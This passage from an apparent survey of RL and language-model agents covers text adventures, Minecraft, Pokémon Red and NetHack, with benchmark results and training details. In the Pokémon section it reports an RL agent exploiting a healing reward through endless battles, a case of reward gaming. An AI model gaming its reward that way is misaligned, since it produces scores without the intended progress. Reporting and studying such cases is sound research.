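The blindfolded agent scored slightly lower than the agent that could read in Zork I and at least as high in the other 11 games. In Pentari, it scored almost twice as much. When Yao and colleagues changed the random events from one playthrough to the next, both agents averaged about 17% of the maximum score.

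A person would find the blindfolded version unplayable. The agent could manage because it played the same game thousands of times and only had to remember which command had led to reward in which situation. To do that, it had to tell situations apart, which it could do from the random numbers but not from the location name alone. Dubey and colleagues had found the same contrast between people and an RL agent in their disguised games.

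The result does not mean that language is useless in text adventures, because the valid list had already removed much of the need for understanding, for example by ruling out attempts to eat a door. CALM had to write its own commands, so it could not have played without reading the text. Yao and colleagues also moved the text-reading part of each agent from Zork I to its sequel Zork III and retrained the rest for 10,000 steps. The agent that had practised guessing commands scored about 1 point out of 7, while agents that learned Zork III from scratch for ten times as long scored about 0.4. The text-reading part of the ordinary DRRN transferred worse than random numbers did.

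An RL agent's score in one text adventure therefore shows how well it has learned that game, but little about its common sense. Yao and colleagues recommend testing agents on games they have not trained on, without the list of valid actions. A language model playing a game for the first time comes close to meeting both conditions, provided it was not trained on the solution.

### Language models and a hundred thousand words of history

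Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes a benchmark that Phan, Mazeika and colleagues made from 25 Infocom games. Each game can take a person more than 30 hours and several hundred exact commands. A language model plays for up to 500 steps without outside tools, with the full game history in its input. It plays each game once with Infocom's official hints and once without.

The main measure, Game Progress, is based on the number of labelled checkpoints passed, out of those a player must pass to finish the game. This avoids some of the problems with NetHack's score. A second measure, Harm, is how often the model takes actions in the game that are harmful to some degree.

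In the first tests, in August 2025, the histories often grew beyond 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models made mistakes about what they had already done. One misidentified the room where it had dropped a matchbook. Others treated objects they had never picked up as part of their inventory. In Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and could not get down again, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own history. All the leading models struggled with the maze in Zork I. As the history grew, they tended to repeat old commands instead of making new plans. More reasoning before each command improved results up to a point.

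These mistakes come from the difficulty of keeping track of a long game, which an RL agent handles by playing the game so often that each situation becomes familiar. They don't suggest a lack of general knowledge, and they have little to do with rare rewards, since the models were not learning from reward.

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that such failures are unavoidable in long unbroken reasoning. Let ρ be the model's probability of being on the right track minus its probability of being on the wrong one, with ρ₀ as the starting value. Under Liao's assumptions, after *L* steps

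$$\rho(L) < \rho_0\, e^{-\gamma L}$$

where γ is a positive constant that depends on how much information the model loses at each step. Liao also reports sudden drops in performance on longer TextWorld games. But the proof assumes a steady loss of information and no outside signal strong enough to correct the model fully. A text adventure replies to every command, and a careful model can type "look" or "inventory" to check its beliefs. The argument is better support for Liao's practical advice, which is to break long tasks into shorter segments and consolidate what the model knows between them.

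*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, January 2026) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Zork I. The models averaged less than 10% of the possible points. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 out of 350, roughly the same as Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's two best beginners and less than XTX. Neither detailed instructions nor a setting that lets the model reason for longer helped. The models kept repeating commands that had failed.

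Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, last updated in April 2026, reports much higher scores under easier conditions. Each model got the text of the manual and a complete guide to winning, and models that can process images also got a map. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 points in 348 actions, costing about $80. A person with the same material scored all 350 points in 360 actions. According to the site, GPT-5.4 Pro nearly reached the end but could not finish because it had died earlier in the game. The score listed for that run is far too low to fit this description, so the result is uncertain. Each model played only once.

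### Remembered walkthroughs and unpublished games

Zork I is almost 50 years old, and the internet is full of walkthroughs for it, so a language model that plays well may be repeating a memorized solution instead of working one out. According to Affine Layer, the models were probably trained on transcripts of the game, and they showed knowledge of its world with very little prompting. The site therefore gave every model the guide, to reduce the advantage of any that had memorized the solution.

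The same tests show that a model can be given the solution and still fail to carry it out. Even with the guide, GPT-4o mini dropped its lantern just before going through the trap door and waited in the cellar until the end of the run. A DeepSeek model reached the troll without the sword, attacked it with the lantern, and then quit the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly got a valuable painting, but it was still carrying the leaflet from the mailbox, so it could not climb the chimney that leads back to the house.

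Each of these runs failed because of a small slip many moves earlier. A player that follows a 350-command guide and gets each command right 99% of the time finishes without a slip only about 3% of the time. Players can recover from some slips in real games, but a model has to notice them first. Gerrits' results also suggest that memory alone is of limited help, since models that could replay a walkthrough would have scored more than 75 points.

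Memorized solutions still make Zork a poor test of whether a model can solve new puzzles. New games avoid this problem, and TextWorld can generate any number of them, although its puzzles are simple. Derek James, who writes about AI on Substack, designed a harder game by hand. His August 2026 post, *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reported the first complete solution.

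The game has ten rooms, and the player needs three keys to open the final door. The main puzzle is a room that rotates when the player turns a crank two rooms away. The player hears a grinding sound, and a diagram on the wall by the crank changes. The player has to walk back to see what happened. Earlier models often treated changing the diagram as the crank's purpose. Other puzzles depend on ordinary knowledge used in an unusual way. In one, the player has to put out a torch because the glowing moss that marks a key's hiding place is visible only in the dark.

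Claude Opus 5 solved the game in 76 turns, while a perfect player would need 48. It first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but when it checked, nothing had changed. It then wrongly guessed that the crank opened a lock elsewhere, but on the way back it noticed a new passage and worked out the connection. It also went through three wrong theories and seven failed turns before working out the magnifying glass that opens one of the compartments.

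James's harness contributed to the success. It let the model draw a map, made it state and revise its hypotheses at every step, and kept a diagram of what caused what. These aids address the failures in TextQuests, where models lost track of places and objects in a long history. James had also adjusted the harness the night before the successful run. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had understood the rotating room in two of three attempts but never finished the game. One success is not enough to tell how much the model contributed and how much the harness did.

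James checked that no hints had leaked between the parts of the system. The model also made a series of wrong guesses, so it was unlikely to be recalling a solution. James had written about the benchmark online since April 2026, so the game was not entirely secret, but it had no body of walkthroughs like Zork's for a model to learn from. However, a ten-room dungeon is much shorter than Zork I, and one person's game is a small sample. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on a larger set of games they have not seen.

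## Minecraft and Pokémon: long games with natural milestones

Minecraft and Pokémon Red take much longer to play than a ten-room text adventure, but both divide naturally into stages. A Minecraft player needs a wooden pickaxe before a stone one, and a Pokémon player has to win eight badges before the final battles. Researchers can therefore reward an agent for each stage without inventing a measure of progress. They have tried both RL and language models on the two games, so readers can compare how much human help each approach needed.

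### From a tree to a diamond

Minecraft is a three-dimensional game in which players dig up blocks and build with them, and each new game generates a different world. It has no final goal. Researchers usually test agents on finding a diamond, a rare item deep underground.

In Minecraft, the player starts with nothing and has to work through a chain of items. Hitting a tree yields logs, which the player turns into planks, sticks and a crafting table. At the table the player makes a wooden pickaxe, which can break stone. The player uses the cobblestone from this to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and a furnace, which smelts the ore into ingots. Ingots and sticks make an iron pickaxe, the first tool that can mine diamonds. With three diamonds and two sticks, the player can make a diamond pickaxe.

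Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, timed proficient Minecraft players on the steps to a diamond pickaxe. The players needed a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table, 2.3 minutes to make stone tools and more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make the pickaxe.

Even the first item is hard for an RL agent to get with Minecraft's ordinary controls. The game reads the mouse and keyboard 20 times a second, and breaking one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks with probability 1/2 at each step succeeds about once in 2^60, or a billion billion, tries, which is about a million times rarer than opening the 20-step combination lock.

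### VPT: copying players from videos

Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided this search by showing the agent how people play. The internet has a huge number of Minecraft videos, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. The researchers filled in the missing actions in four steps:

1. They paid people to play normally while a program recorded every key press and mouse movement, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
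2. They trained a network to work out the action at each moment from the video frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
3. They ran this network on about 70,000 hours of online videos, which they had filtered from 270,000 hours.
4. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters to imitate the labelled videos, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

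Labelling the actions in a video is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result of each action. Hambro and colleagues had tried the same method on human NetHack games with poor results, but they had trained their labelling network on random play, whereas the paid Minecraft players reached most of the situations in the videos. Baker and colleagues later found that about 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly as good.

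The resulting policy chopped trees and made planks, but it built only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players built 5.44. Training it further to imitate recordings of people building a simple house raised the number of tables 213-fold and led the agent to make stone tools. The researchers then used RL with a smaller version of the model to reach diamonds.

They designed the reward by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe. It covers 15 items, each up to the quantity a player would need, except that diamonds and diamond pickaxes are rewarded without limit. Items of wood and stone are worth 1 point, those involving coal 2, those involving iron 4 and those involving diamond 8. For an item the player needs in bulk, the points are spread over the whole quantity, so each of the first 20 planks earns a twentieth of a point.

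Training also penalized the agent for drifting away from the pretrained policy. A similar penalty later helped NetHack agents keep their skills. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% with every round of training, falling to about 0.03 after the experiment's 4,000 or so rounds. The penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, the bonus pushes it towards random key presses, while the penalty pushes it towards what a person would probably do.

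| Starting point for RL | What the agent learned to make or collect |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Policy trained on all videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| The same, after more imitation of early-game videos | Everything, including diamond pickaxes |
| The same, but without the penalty for drifting | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

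The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 57% for people with the same goal and time limit. It collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12%. The agent was about as good as a person at finding diamonds but worse at making the diamond pickaxe.

All four agents had the same controls and were rewarded for the same items, so the milestone rewards alone were not enough for an agent to make progress. Even with 15 rewarded items, rewards are rare, and people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior, since the fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down after making the wooden pickaxe, which leaves behind the crafting table needed to make the stone pickaxe.

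### DreamerV3: learning inside its own predictions

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained an agent, DreamerV3, that collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. Their paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Like its predecessor DreamerV2, which did best in the first Crafter tests, DreamerV3 learns a world model of the game and practises inside that model's predictions.

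The world model has a compact code *z* for what the agent currently sees and a memory *h* of what has happened so far. At each step, it updates the memory using the previous memory, code and action. It predicts the next code from the memory alone, before seeing the next screen. It then uses the memory and the code to predict the reward and whether the game will continue, and to reconstruct the screen. Training compares these predictions with what happened in the real game.

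To practise, the agent starts from a moment in its stored games. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, the policy picks another action, and so on for 15 steps without the real game. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come later. The program then combines the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates into a target for each imagined step:

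$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\bigl((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\bigr)$$

In this formula, *r* is the predicted reward, *c* the predicted probability that the game continues, *v* the critic's estimate, and γ the discount factor, 0.997. Because λ is 0.95, the target depends mostly on the imagined rewards and a little on the critic at each step. At the end of the imagined sequence, the target is just the critic's estimate. The policy becomes more likely to choose actions that led to better results than the critic's estimate.

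The agent needs less real play because it can practise from the same stored moment many times. In Minecraft, it trained on each real step about 32 times on average. The world model also learns from every screen, whether or not a reward arrives. On 14 test tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what the agent saw and much less on learning from rewards.

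The agent imagines only 15 steps at a time, less than a second of play at 20 steps a second, so it cannot imagine the whole route to a diamond. The discount factor gives it an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds, and shrinks a reward 5,000 steps away to less than a millionth of its size. To learn behaviour that takes minutes, the agent needs rewards along the way.

Hafner and colleagues rewarded their Minecraft agent for reaching 12 milestones, each an item on the way from a log to a diamond. The agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each item in an episode. It also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost.

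They also made the controls easier. Crafting an item took a single action instead of dragging objects in a menu with the mouse. A special setting for breaking blocks meant the agent didn't have to hold a key down for a long time, which removed the problem of the 60 attacks. The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel image but also received exact counts of the items it held and a record of the milestones it had passed.

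Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, and each run took 8.9 days on one graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond during training. At the end of training, the agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, which lasted up to 30 minutes.

Three other RL methods played with the same rewards and controls. None of their runs found a diamond, although some made an iron pickaxe.

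| Method | Average reward after 100 million steps (12 for all items) |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 6.3 |
| PPO | 5.1 |

DreamerV3 is the strongest evidence that RL can manage without pretrained knowledge in a game like this. It had to learn from scratch what trees are for and that logs can be made into planks. But the list of 12 rewarded items is human knowledge, because it marks out the route to the diamond. All ten runs used it, so they do not show that the agent could find a diamond if only the diamond were rewarded.

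Results from Atari suggest that DreamerV3 would struggle if rewards were rarer. With the same settings, it averaged 1,852 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, compared with 2,368 for PPO, and it scored 0 on Pitfall. On Private Eye, where rewards are also rare, it scored 26,432 to PPO's 73. A world model can help an agent learn much more from the rewards it finds, but it does not reliably help the agent find the first one.

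*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a later agent from the same line of research. It again uses human recordings, learning its world model from videos of people playing Minecraft. In tests, a series of prompts guides the agent through intermediate tasks on the way to diamonds, so people still supply the milestones.

### Voyager: a language model that writes its own tools

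*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trained no network and relied on what GPT-4 had already learned about Minecraft, such as the fact that a stone pickaxe comes before an iron one. GPT-4 controlled the game by writing short programs. Its input was text about the player's inventory, health and position and about nearby blocks and creatures, with no images of the screen.

Voyager repeats a cycle:

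1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's situation, with the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible.
2. It writes a program for the task, with the five most relevant programs from its library as examples.
3. The program runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages and reports such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks", and revises the program.
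4. A separate copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the program goes into the library, and if four attempts fail, GPT-4 proposes another task.

The library prevents the kind of forgetting that hurt fine-tuned agents in NetHack, because learning a new skill cannot overwrite an old one. It also shortens the horizon, since one line of a new program can call an earlier program that takes hundreds of actions.

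Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with AutoGPT, a general tool that also used GPT-4 to divide a goal into smaller ones. The table gives the average number of attempts each system needed to make its first tool of each kind. Each attempt involved writing or revising a program, and each system had three runs of up to 160 attempts.

| First tool made of | AutoGPT | Voyager without the library | Voyager |
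|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | never | never | 102 (one run of three) |

The library made little difference until the iron stage. Its value was clearer when the player started in a new world with an empty inventory and had to make a diamond pickaxe. Voyager succeeded in all three attempts with the library and in two without it. Voyager also discovered 93% fewer items when tasks came in a random order instead of being chosen by GPT-4, and 73% fewer when it did not check whether a task was complete.

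GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which does not exist in Minecraft, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. It corrected many of these mistakes using the game's error messages, which a language model that only gives advice would not receive.

Much of Voyager's success came from another human-written tool, Mineflayer. This software library for Minecraft bots gives Voyager's programs ready-made functions for actions like mining a block or crafting an item. One mining call replaces the 60 attacks that RL from scratch failed to learn, along with the steering and aiming. Wang and colleagues say it would be unfair to compare Voyager with agents that use the screen and low-level controls, because the project did not aim to solve perception or movement.

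| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human material | 70,000 hours of video and about 2,000 hours of recorded play | None | GPT-4's training text |
| Practice in the game | 16.8 billion frames | 100 million steps per run | Up to 160 attempts at writing programs per run |
| Computing | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, then 80 and 56,719 ordinary processors for 6 days | One graphics processor for 8.9 days | Calls to GPT-4 |
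| Reward | Points for 15 items | Points for 12 items | None: GPT-4 sets tasks and judges the results |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with crafting as one action | Ready-made functions |
| Result | Diamonds in almost 20% of 10-minute episodes | Diamonds in every run but only 0.4% of final episodes | Diamond tool in one run of three |

VPT had the hardest controls and got the most reliable results, but it had by far the most data and computing power. DreamerV3 used no videos and about 1/170 as much play as VPT's RL stage. Without runs that give these methods the same controls, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the videos and how much from the extra play.

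### Pokémon Red with hand-made rewards

Pokémon Red, a 1996 game for Nintendo's Game Boy, has a story that the player must follow. The player explores a map, catches creatures, trains them in turn-based battles and defeats eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge. The player then faces the Elite Four and the Champion. Unlike Minecraft, the game has the same map every time, so an agent can memorize one route.

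Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City, where the second gym is. Their agent received a shrunken greyscale screen, a small map of places it had already visited, the health and level of its creatures, and a record of completed story events. It pressed one of seven buttons at each step. Each episode was initially limited to 10,240 steps, and the limit grew by 2,048 for each completed event.

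The game has no score, so the researchers built the whole reward themselves:

- 2 points for each completed event, such as winning a battle against a trainer
- 0.005 points for each new square of the map
- 2.5 points times the fraction of its health that each creature regains
- half a point for each level of the agent's creatures, up to a combined total of 22 levels, and an eighth of a point for each level above that

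With these numbers, 400 new squares are worth as much as one event. The balance between them turned out to be delicate.

| Player | Beat the first gym leader | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with all rewards | 99% | 85% |
| Without the reward for new squares | 0% | 0% |
| With ten times the reward for new squares | 4% | 0% |
| Without the reward for healing | 99% | 91% |
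| Without the reward for levels | 95% | 79% |

Without a reward for visiting new squares, the agent barely left the starting town and visited about 35 squares. When that reward was too large, the agent did little besides walk, avoiding battles and menus to save steps for walking. The human players needed about 11,200 steps to reach Cerulean City, and the standard agent needed about 25,300.

The agent exploited the healing reward. When it started with the plant creature Bulbasaur, it found that Bulbasaur and wild bats called Zubats could drain health from each other. These battles went on almost forever, and the agent kept collecting rewards for healing and never reached Cerulean City. Without the healing reward, it reached the city in 26% of episodes.

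The choice of the first creature is a clear case of failed credit assignment. In most experiments the agent began after this choice, but in one it had to choose. It consistently took the fire creature Charmander because it was one step closer than the water creature Squirtle, which is much better against the first gym leader's rock creatures.

With a discount factor of 0.997, delaying the event's 2 points by one step lowers their value by 0.006 points. The 2 points for beating the gym leader come more than 3,000 steps later, so they are worth only about 0.0002 points when the agent chooses. Hurrying therefore gave the agent a higher discounted reward.

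No version of the agent got past the bushy tree that blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, the player must find an item that teaches the move Cut, teach the move to a Pokémon that can learn it, stand in front of the tree and choose Cut from a menu. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this, and the agent received no reward for the separate steps. Pleines and colleagues could have added such a reward, but they warn that every further reward may create new loopholes.

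Memory made a large difference to one quest that requires the agent to do three things in the right order without leaving a house. With faster text and no battle animations, 71% of the agents without memory visited the house, but only 19% finished the quest. Agents with memory reached the city less often, but nearly all of those that did completed the quest. Training the agents with memory took 24 days per run instead of 36 hours because the researchers used ordinary processors.

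Agents in this game are still fragile. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes agents that get stuck in loops, repeatedly open menus or wander about. Its system adds dense rewards and several mechanisms to counter loops, but its goals are only to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass and win the first battle.

### Finishing the game with a small network

A second project, by David Rubinstein and colleagues, trained an agent that played through to the Champion, as announced in *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (March 2025). *RL Algorithm and Policy*, a page of the project's documentation, describes a network with memory and only about 5 million parameters, trained with PPO. According to another page, *The Environment*, a first playthrough takes the average person about 25 hours, while training took between seven hours and a week.

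The agent's network received more information than a human player sees on the screen, including the contents of the bag, the types, moves and statistics of each Pokémon, and 2,560 event records from the game's memory. Because the game is long, the researchers periodically cleared the record of places the agent had visited, without restarting the game, so that the agent could earn exploration rewards there again.

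They also let the software around the game do part of the playing:

- It threw away unimportant items when the bag was full and supplied unlimited money.
- It taught creatures the moves Surf and Strength, and used Surf on the map.
- It solved the puzzles that involve pushing boulders with Strength.
- It played the flute that wakes a sleeping creature blocking a road.

Some of these scripts guard against situations the agent could not recover from, such as running out of money. Others make up for the agent's lack of common sense. A person who reads "Surf" on an item guesses that it lets a creature cross water, but an RL agent cannot infer this from the name. The researchers wanted to avoid scripts and expected that more tuning would let them remove some. They had already removed the ones that taught and used Cut, and the trained agent could still get past the tree that stopped Pleines and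 colleagues' agents.

They also gave the agent a favourable start, after the first errand and with a creature that can learn Cut. The route ensured that it received Lapras, which can learn both Surf and Strength.

About half of the game's objectives involve battles, but *Pokémon Battling* notes that an RL agent can finish the game without being taught how to battle, since higher levels can make up for poor tactics.

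A commenter on the announcement objected that parts of the game, such as the storyline about the criminal gang Team Rocket, seemed to rely on rewards that "smuggle in" game knowledge. That description is fair. The network learned to move, fight and find its way through a game of many thousands of steps, but people told it which places and events mattered and took over some of the steps it could not discover.

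### Language models on Pokémon

Language models start with the knowledge that these scripts supplied. Pokémon Red is one of the best documented games, and training on its guides teaches a model what Surf does and which creature beats which gym leader. In early 2025, Pleines and colleagues noted that Anthropic's agent had earned the third badge, which requires using Cut and solving a puzzle with hidden switches. Their own agents had never reached that gym.

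The models were very slow, however. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, after 813 hours. The developer was still changing the harness during that run, and a second run with the finished harness took about 406 hours. The harness read map data from the game's memory and let the model call helpers to find paths and solve boulder puzzles. OpenAI's o3 took about 18,000 steps to finish Pokémon Red, and GPT-5 took about 6,500 in August 2025. Each step is one decision by the model and can include several button presses, so these counts are not comparable with an RL agent's steps.

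Claude took longer, beating Pokémon Red after more than a year of attempts with successive models, according to *on getting unstuck*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter argued that Claude has some unusual deficiency that makes it worse at this kind of problem than most small children. Claude may have had the same trouble as models in text adventures, which lost track of what they had already tried.

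Progress in 2026 has been faster. In June, Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, by itself.

In September, Jev, a decision model that is not a language model, finished Pokémon Red in under a week. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev only had to pick from a list of choices. Such a list removes much of the difficulty, as Jericho's list of valid commands did in text adventures. Claude Opus 5 also helped Jev when it reached a dead end.

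## Language models playing NetHack

Guides to NetHack have been online for many years, so a language model starts with much of what a skilled player has read. The same is true of Pokémon Red, but that game has one fixed map, and a lost battle sets the player back only a little. In NetHack every game has a new dungeon, and one bad decision can end the game. Trained agents fail in NetHack partly because they lack knowledge of the game. Language models have that knowledge, so their results show how hard the game is even with it.

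### BALROG and its measure of progress

*BALROG* tests language models on six games that researchers had already used for RL: BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld, Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack. In BabyAI, the player follows short instructions, such as to go to a blue ball and then pick up a grey key. Baba Is AI has 40 puzzles whose rules are written in word blocks within the level. A player who pushes a block out of the sentence "wall is stop" can walk through walls.

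| Game | Typical number of turns to finish | Time people need to master it |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 10 | seconds |
| TextWorld | 100 | minutes |
| Baba Is AI | 100 | hours |
| MiniHack | 100 | hours |
| Crafter | 1,000 | hours |
| NetHack | 10,000 to 100,000 | years |

The harness starts with a prompt that explains the goal, lists the commands and gives a few tips. At each step it describes the hero's surroundings in words, and in NetHack it adds the map drawn in text characters. The model replies with one command. It sees its last 16 observations and commands, but in NetHack the harness shows the inventory and the hero's health only for the current step, to save space. If the reply is not a valid command, the harness tells the model so and plays a default move, such as a step north. The models had no training on the games and saw no examples of good play. A single recorded human game of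 NetHack can exceed 700,000 tokens, which made examples too expensive to include.

Each game has a score from 0 to 100%. For NetHack, the benchmark's developers did not use the game's own points, which are a poor guide to progress. They went back to the human games that Hambro and colleagues had collected and calculated how often players who reached a given dungeon level, or a given experience level, went on to win. An agent that reached dungeon level *d* and experience level *x* gets the higher of the two figures:

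$$\text{progression} = 100\% \times \max\bigl(P(\text{win} \mid d),\; P(\text{win} \mid x)\bigr)$$

Level 1 counts as 0% and a win as 100%. If 5% of the people who reach a certain dungeon level go on to win, an agent that reaches it scores 5% even if it dies on the next turn, unless its experience level earns it more.

The agent's chance of winning may be much lower than its progression. People who reach deep levels have usually collected good equipment, while an agent can rush down the stairs unprepared and receive the same credit. Progression also rewards a hero for staying near the entrance and gaining experience, but less than the game's score does, because progression caps the credit for experience.

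In the first BALROG tests, in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best across the six games, averaging about 32%. On NetHack, BALROG's documentation page, *NetHack Learning Environment*, lists 1.57% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 0.37% for GPT-4o. Several models scored zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also saw an image of the screen, played the best single game, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Each NetHack average comes from only five games, and GPT-4o's standard error is as large as its score. Epoch AI's description of *BALROG* gives 5 to 25 runs per task across the benchmark.

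Images did not help most models. With images, GPT-4o's average across the games fell to 22.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly. The models also explored badly. In a TextWorld game where the player must find a coin in a 40-room house, they returned to rooms they had already searched, and GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts.

### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Many of the models' NetHack games ended because of mistakes that any guide warns about, such as eating rotten food or climbing the stairs on level 1, which takes the hero out of the dungeon and ends the game. To find out whether the models knew about these dangers, the researchers asked seven of them five questions in a separate conversation, about eating rotten food, eating too much, leaving by the stairs on level 1, making a monster invisible, and praying to an angry god. They then checked whether the same models avoided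 these mistakes when they played.

Asked about five actions, GPT-4o recognized all of them as bad ideas, but it still ate rotten food and left the dungeon in its games. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters recognized three of the five as bad ideas and made all five mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered both questions about eating incorrectly, yet avoided both mistakes in its games. The models also died from overeating when the prompt warned against it.

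*BALROG* calls this a "knowing-doing gap". The questionnaire is small, the researchers graded it by hand, and several models never encountered some of the situations. Still, the results suggest that missing knowledge alone doesn't explain these deaths. A question about rotten food mentions the danger, but in the game the model has to notice that a corpse is old and remember that this matters while it is thinking about something else.

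The standard prompt may have widened the gap, because it asked for the next command without any reasoning first. The best NetHack result came from o1-preview, the model that reasons at length before it answers, but 1.57% is still very little progress.

### Code skills instead of key presses

Models may also play badly because they have to make too many decisions. Walking down a corridor can take dozens of commands, and each is a chance to make a mistake. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) introduces CodeHack, a library of 78 NetHack skills written in Python. With one command the model can explore a level, fight a monster hand to hand, pick up armour, leave a shop or escape from danger. Each skill issues the necessary key presses, reacts to what happens, and returns control to the model when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as the hero losing health.

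The researchers compared agents that could use only single key presses (primitive actions), only skills, or both. All three used the same software to store the map, track the inventory and report when the hero was making no progress, so the differences between them come from the available actions. Fourteen models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families played without any training on the game.

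| Average over 14 models | Key presses | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| NetHack score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per episode | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |
| Tokens per episode | 6.7 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 million |

Skills nearly tripled progression and cut the cost by 86%, mainly because the model made only about a fifth as many decisions. The dollar figures depend heavily on one or two expensive models (the standard error of the $4.35 is $3.56), but skills were cheaper for most models. Larger models generally gained more depth from skills. Llama with skills reached 1.7 times the depth it reached with key presses at 3 billion parameters, and 3 times at 70 billion.

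GPT-5, the strongest of the fourteen models, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% with key presses. It reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of games with skills and in 3% with key presses. On seven small MiniHack tasks, skills raised its success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. On one of these tasks, which requires the hero to find and use a wand of death, the rate rose from 28% to 97%.

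Fewer decisions also mean fewer chances to make a mistake. A player who gets each decision right 99% of the time makes 100 decisions without a mistake in 37% of attempts, and 20 decisions in 82%. Many mistakes in NetHack are harmless, so the true effect is probably smaller.

A skill library cannot cover everything that happens in NetHack. In one game, the version of GPT-5 that could use both skills and key presses entered a closed vault, where a guard demanded that the hero drop the gold. No skill drops gold, so after several useless skill calls GPT-5 switched to key presses, dropped the gold, followed the guard's corridor out and went back to the exploring skill. In another game it used key presses to throw a javelin when the ranged combat skill did nothing.

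With both kinds of action, a model kept 95% of the progression it had with skills alone but cost more than twice as much. Removing whole groups of skills from the library generally hurt agents with both kinds of action less than those with only skills.

Even with skills, the average hero died on the third level of a dungeon with more than 50. The skill library contains no long-term plan, so the model had to manage food and equipment and judge when the hero was strong enough to go down.

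### Training a language model on the game

The researchers then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion, using PPO. The reward was the total change in NetHack's score over all the key presses that a skill issued. The table compares the models before training and after 264 updates.

| Model and actions | Dungeon level before | Dungeon level after | Progression before | Progression after |
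|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, key presses | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.12% | 1.54% |
| Llama, both | 1.48 | 4.80 | 0.90% | 3.37% |
| Llama, skills | 2.48 | 4.85 | 1.59% | 3.45% |
| Qwen, key presses | 1.17 | 1.54 | 0.29% | 1.94% |
| Qwen, both | 1.81 | 4.97 | 0.94% | 3.64% |
| Qwen, skills | 2.45 | 5.51 | 1.49% | 4.36% |

On average, training took the agents with skills 2.7 levels deeper and the agents with key presses less than 0.4 levels deeper, a ratio of 7.2. The ratio was 8.6 for agents with both kinds of action.

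Skills look best when agents are compared by depth. The average gain in progression was 2.4 percentage points with skills and 1.5 with key presses, a ratio of only about 1.5, and the ratio for score was about 1.7. During training, the agents with key presses earned points and experience while staying close to the entrance, as many earlier agents trained on score had done.

Rare rewards probably explain much of the difference in depth. Before training, Llama with key presses reached dungeon level 1.08 on average, so it went downstairs in at most 8% of its games and PPO had few descents to learn from. With skills, the same untrained model reached level 2.48 on average and regularly earned the points for a new level.

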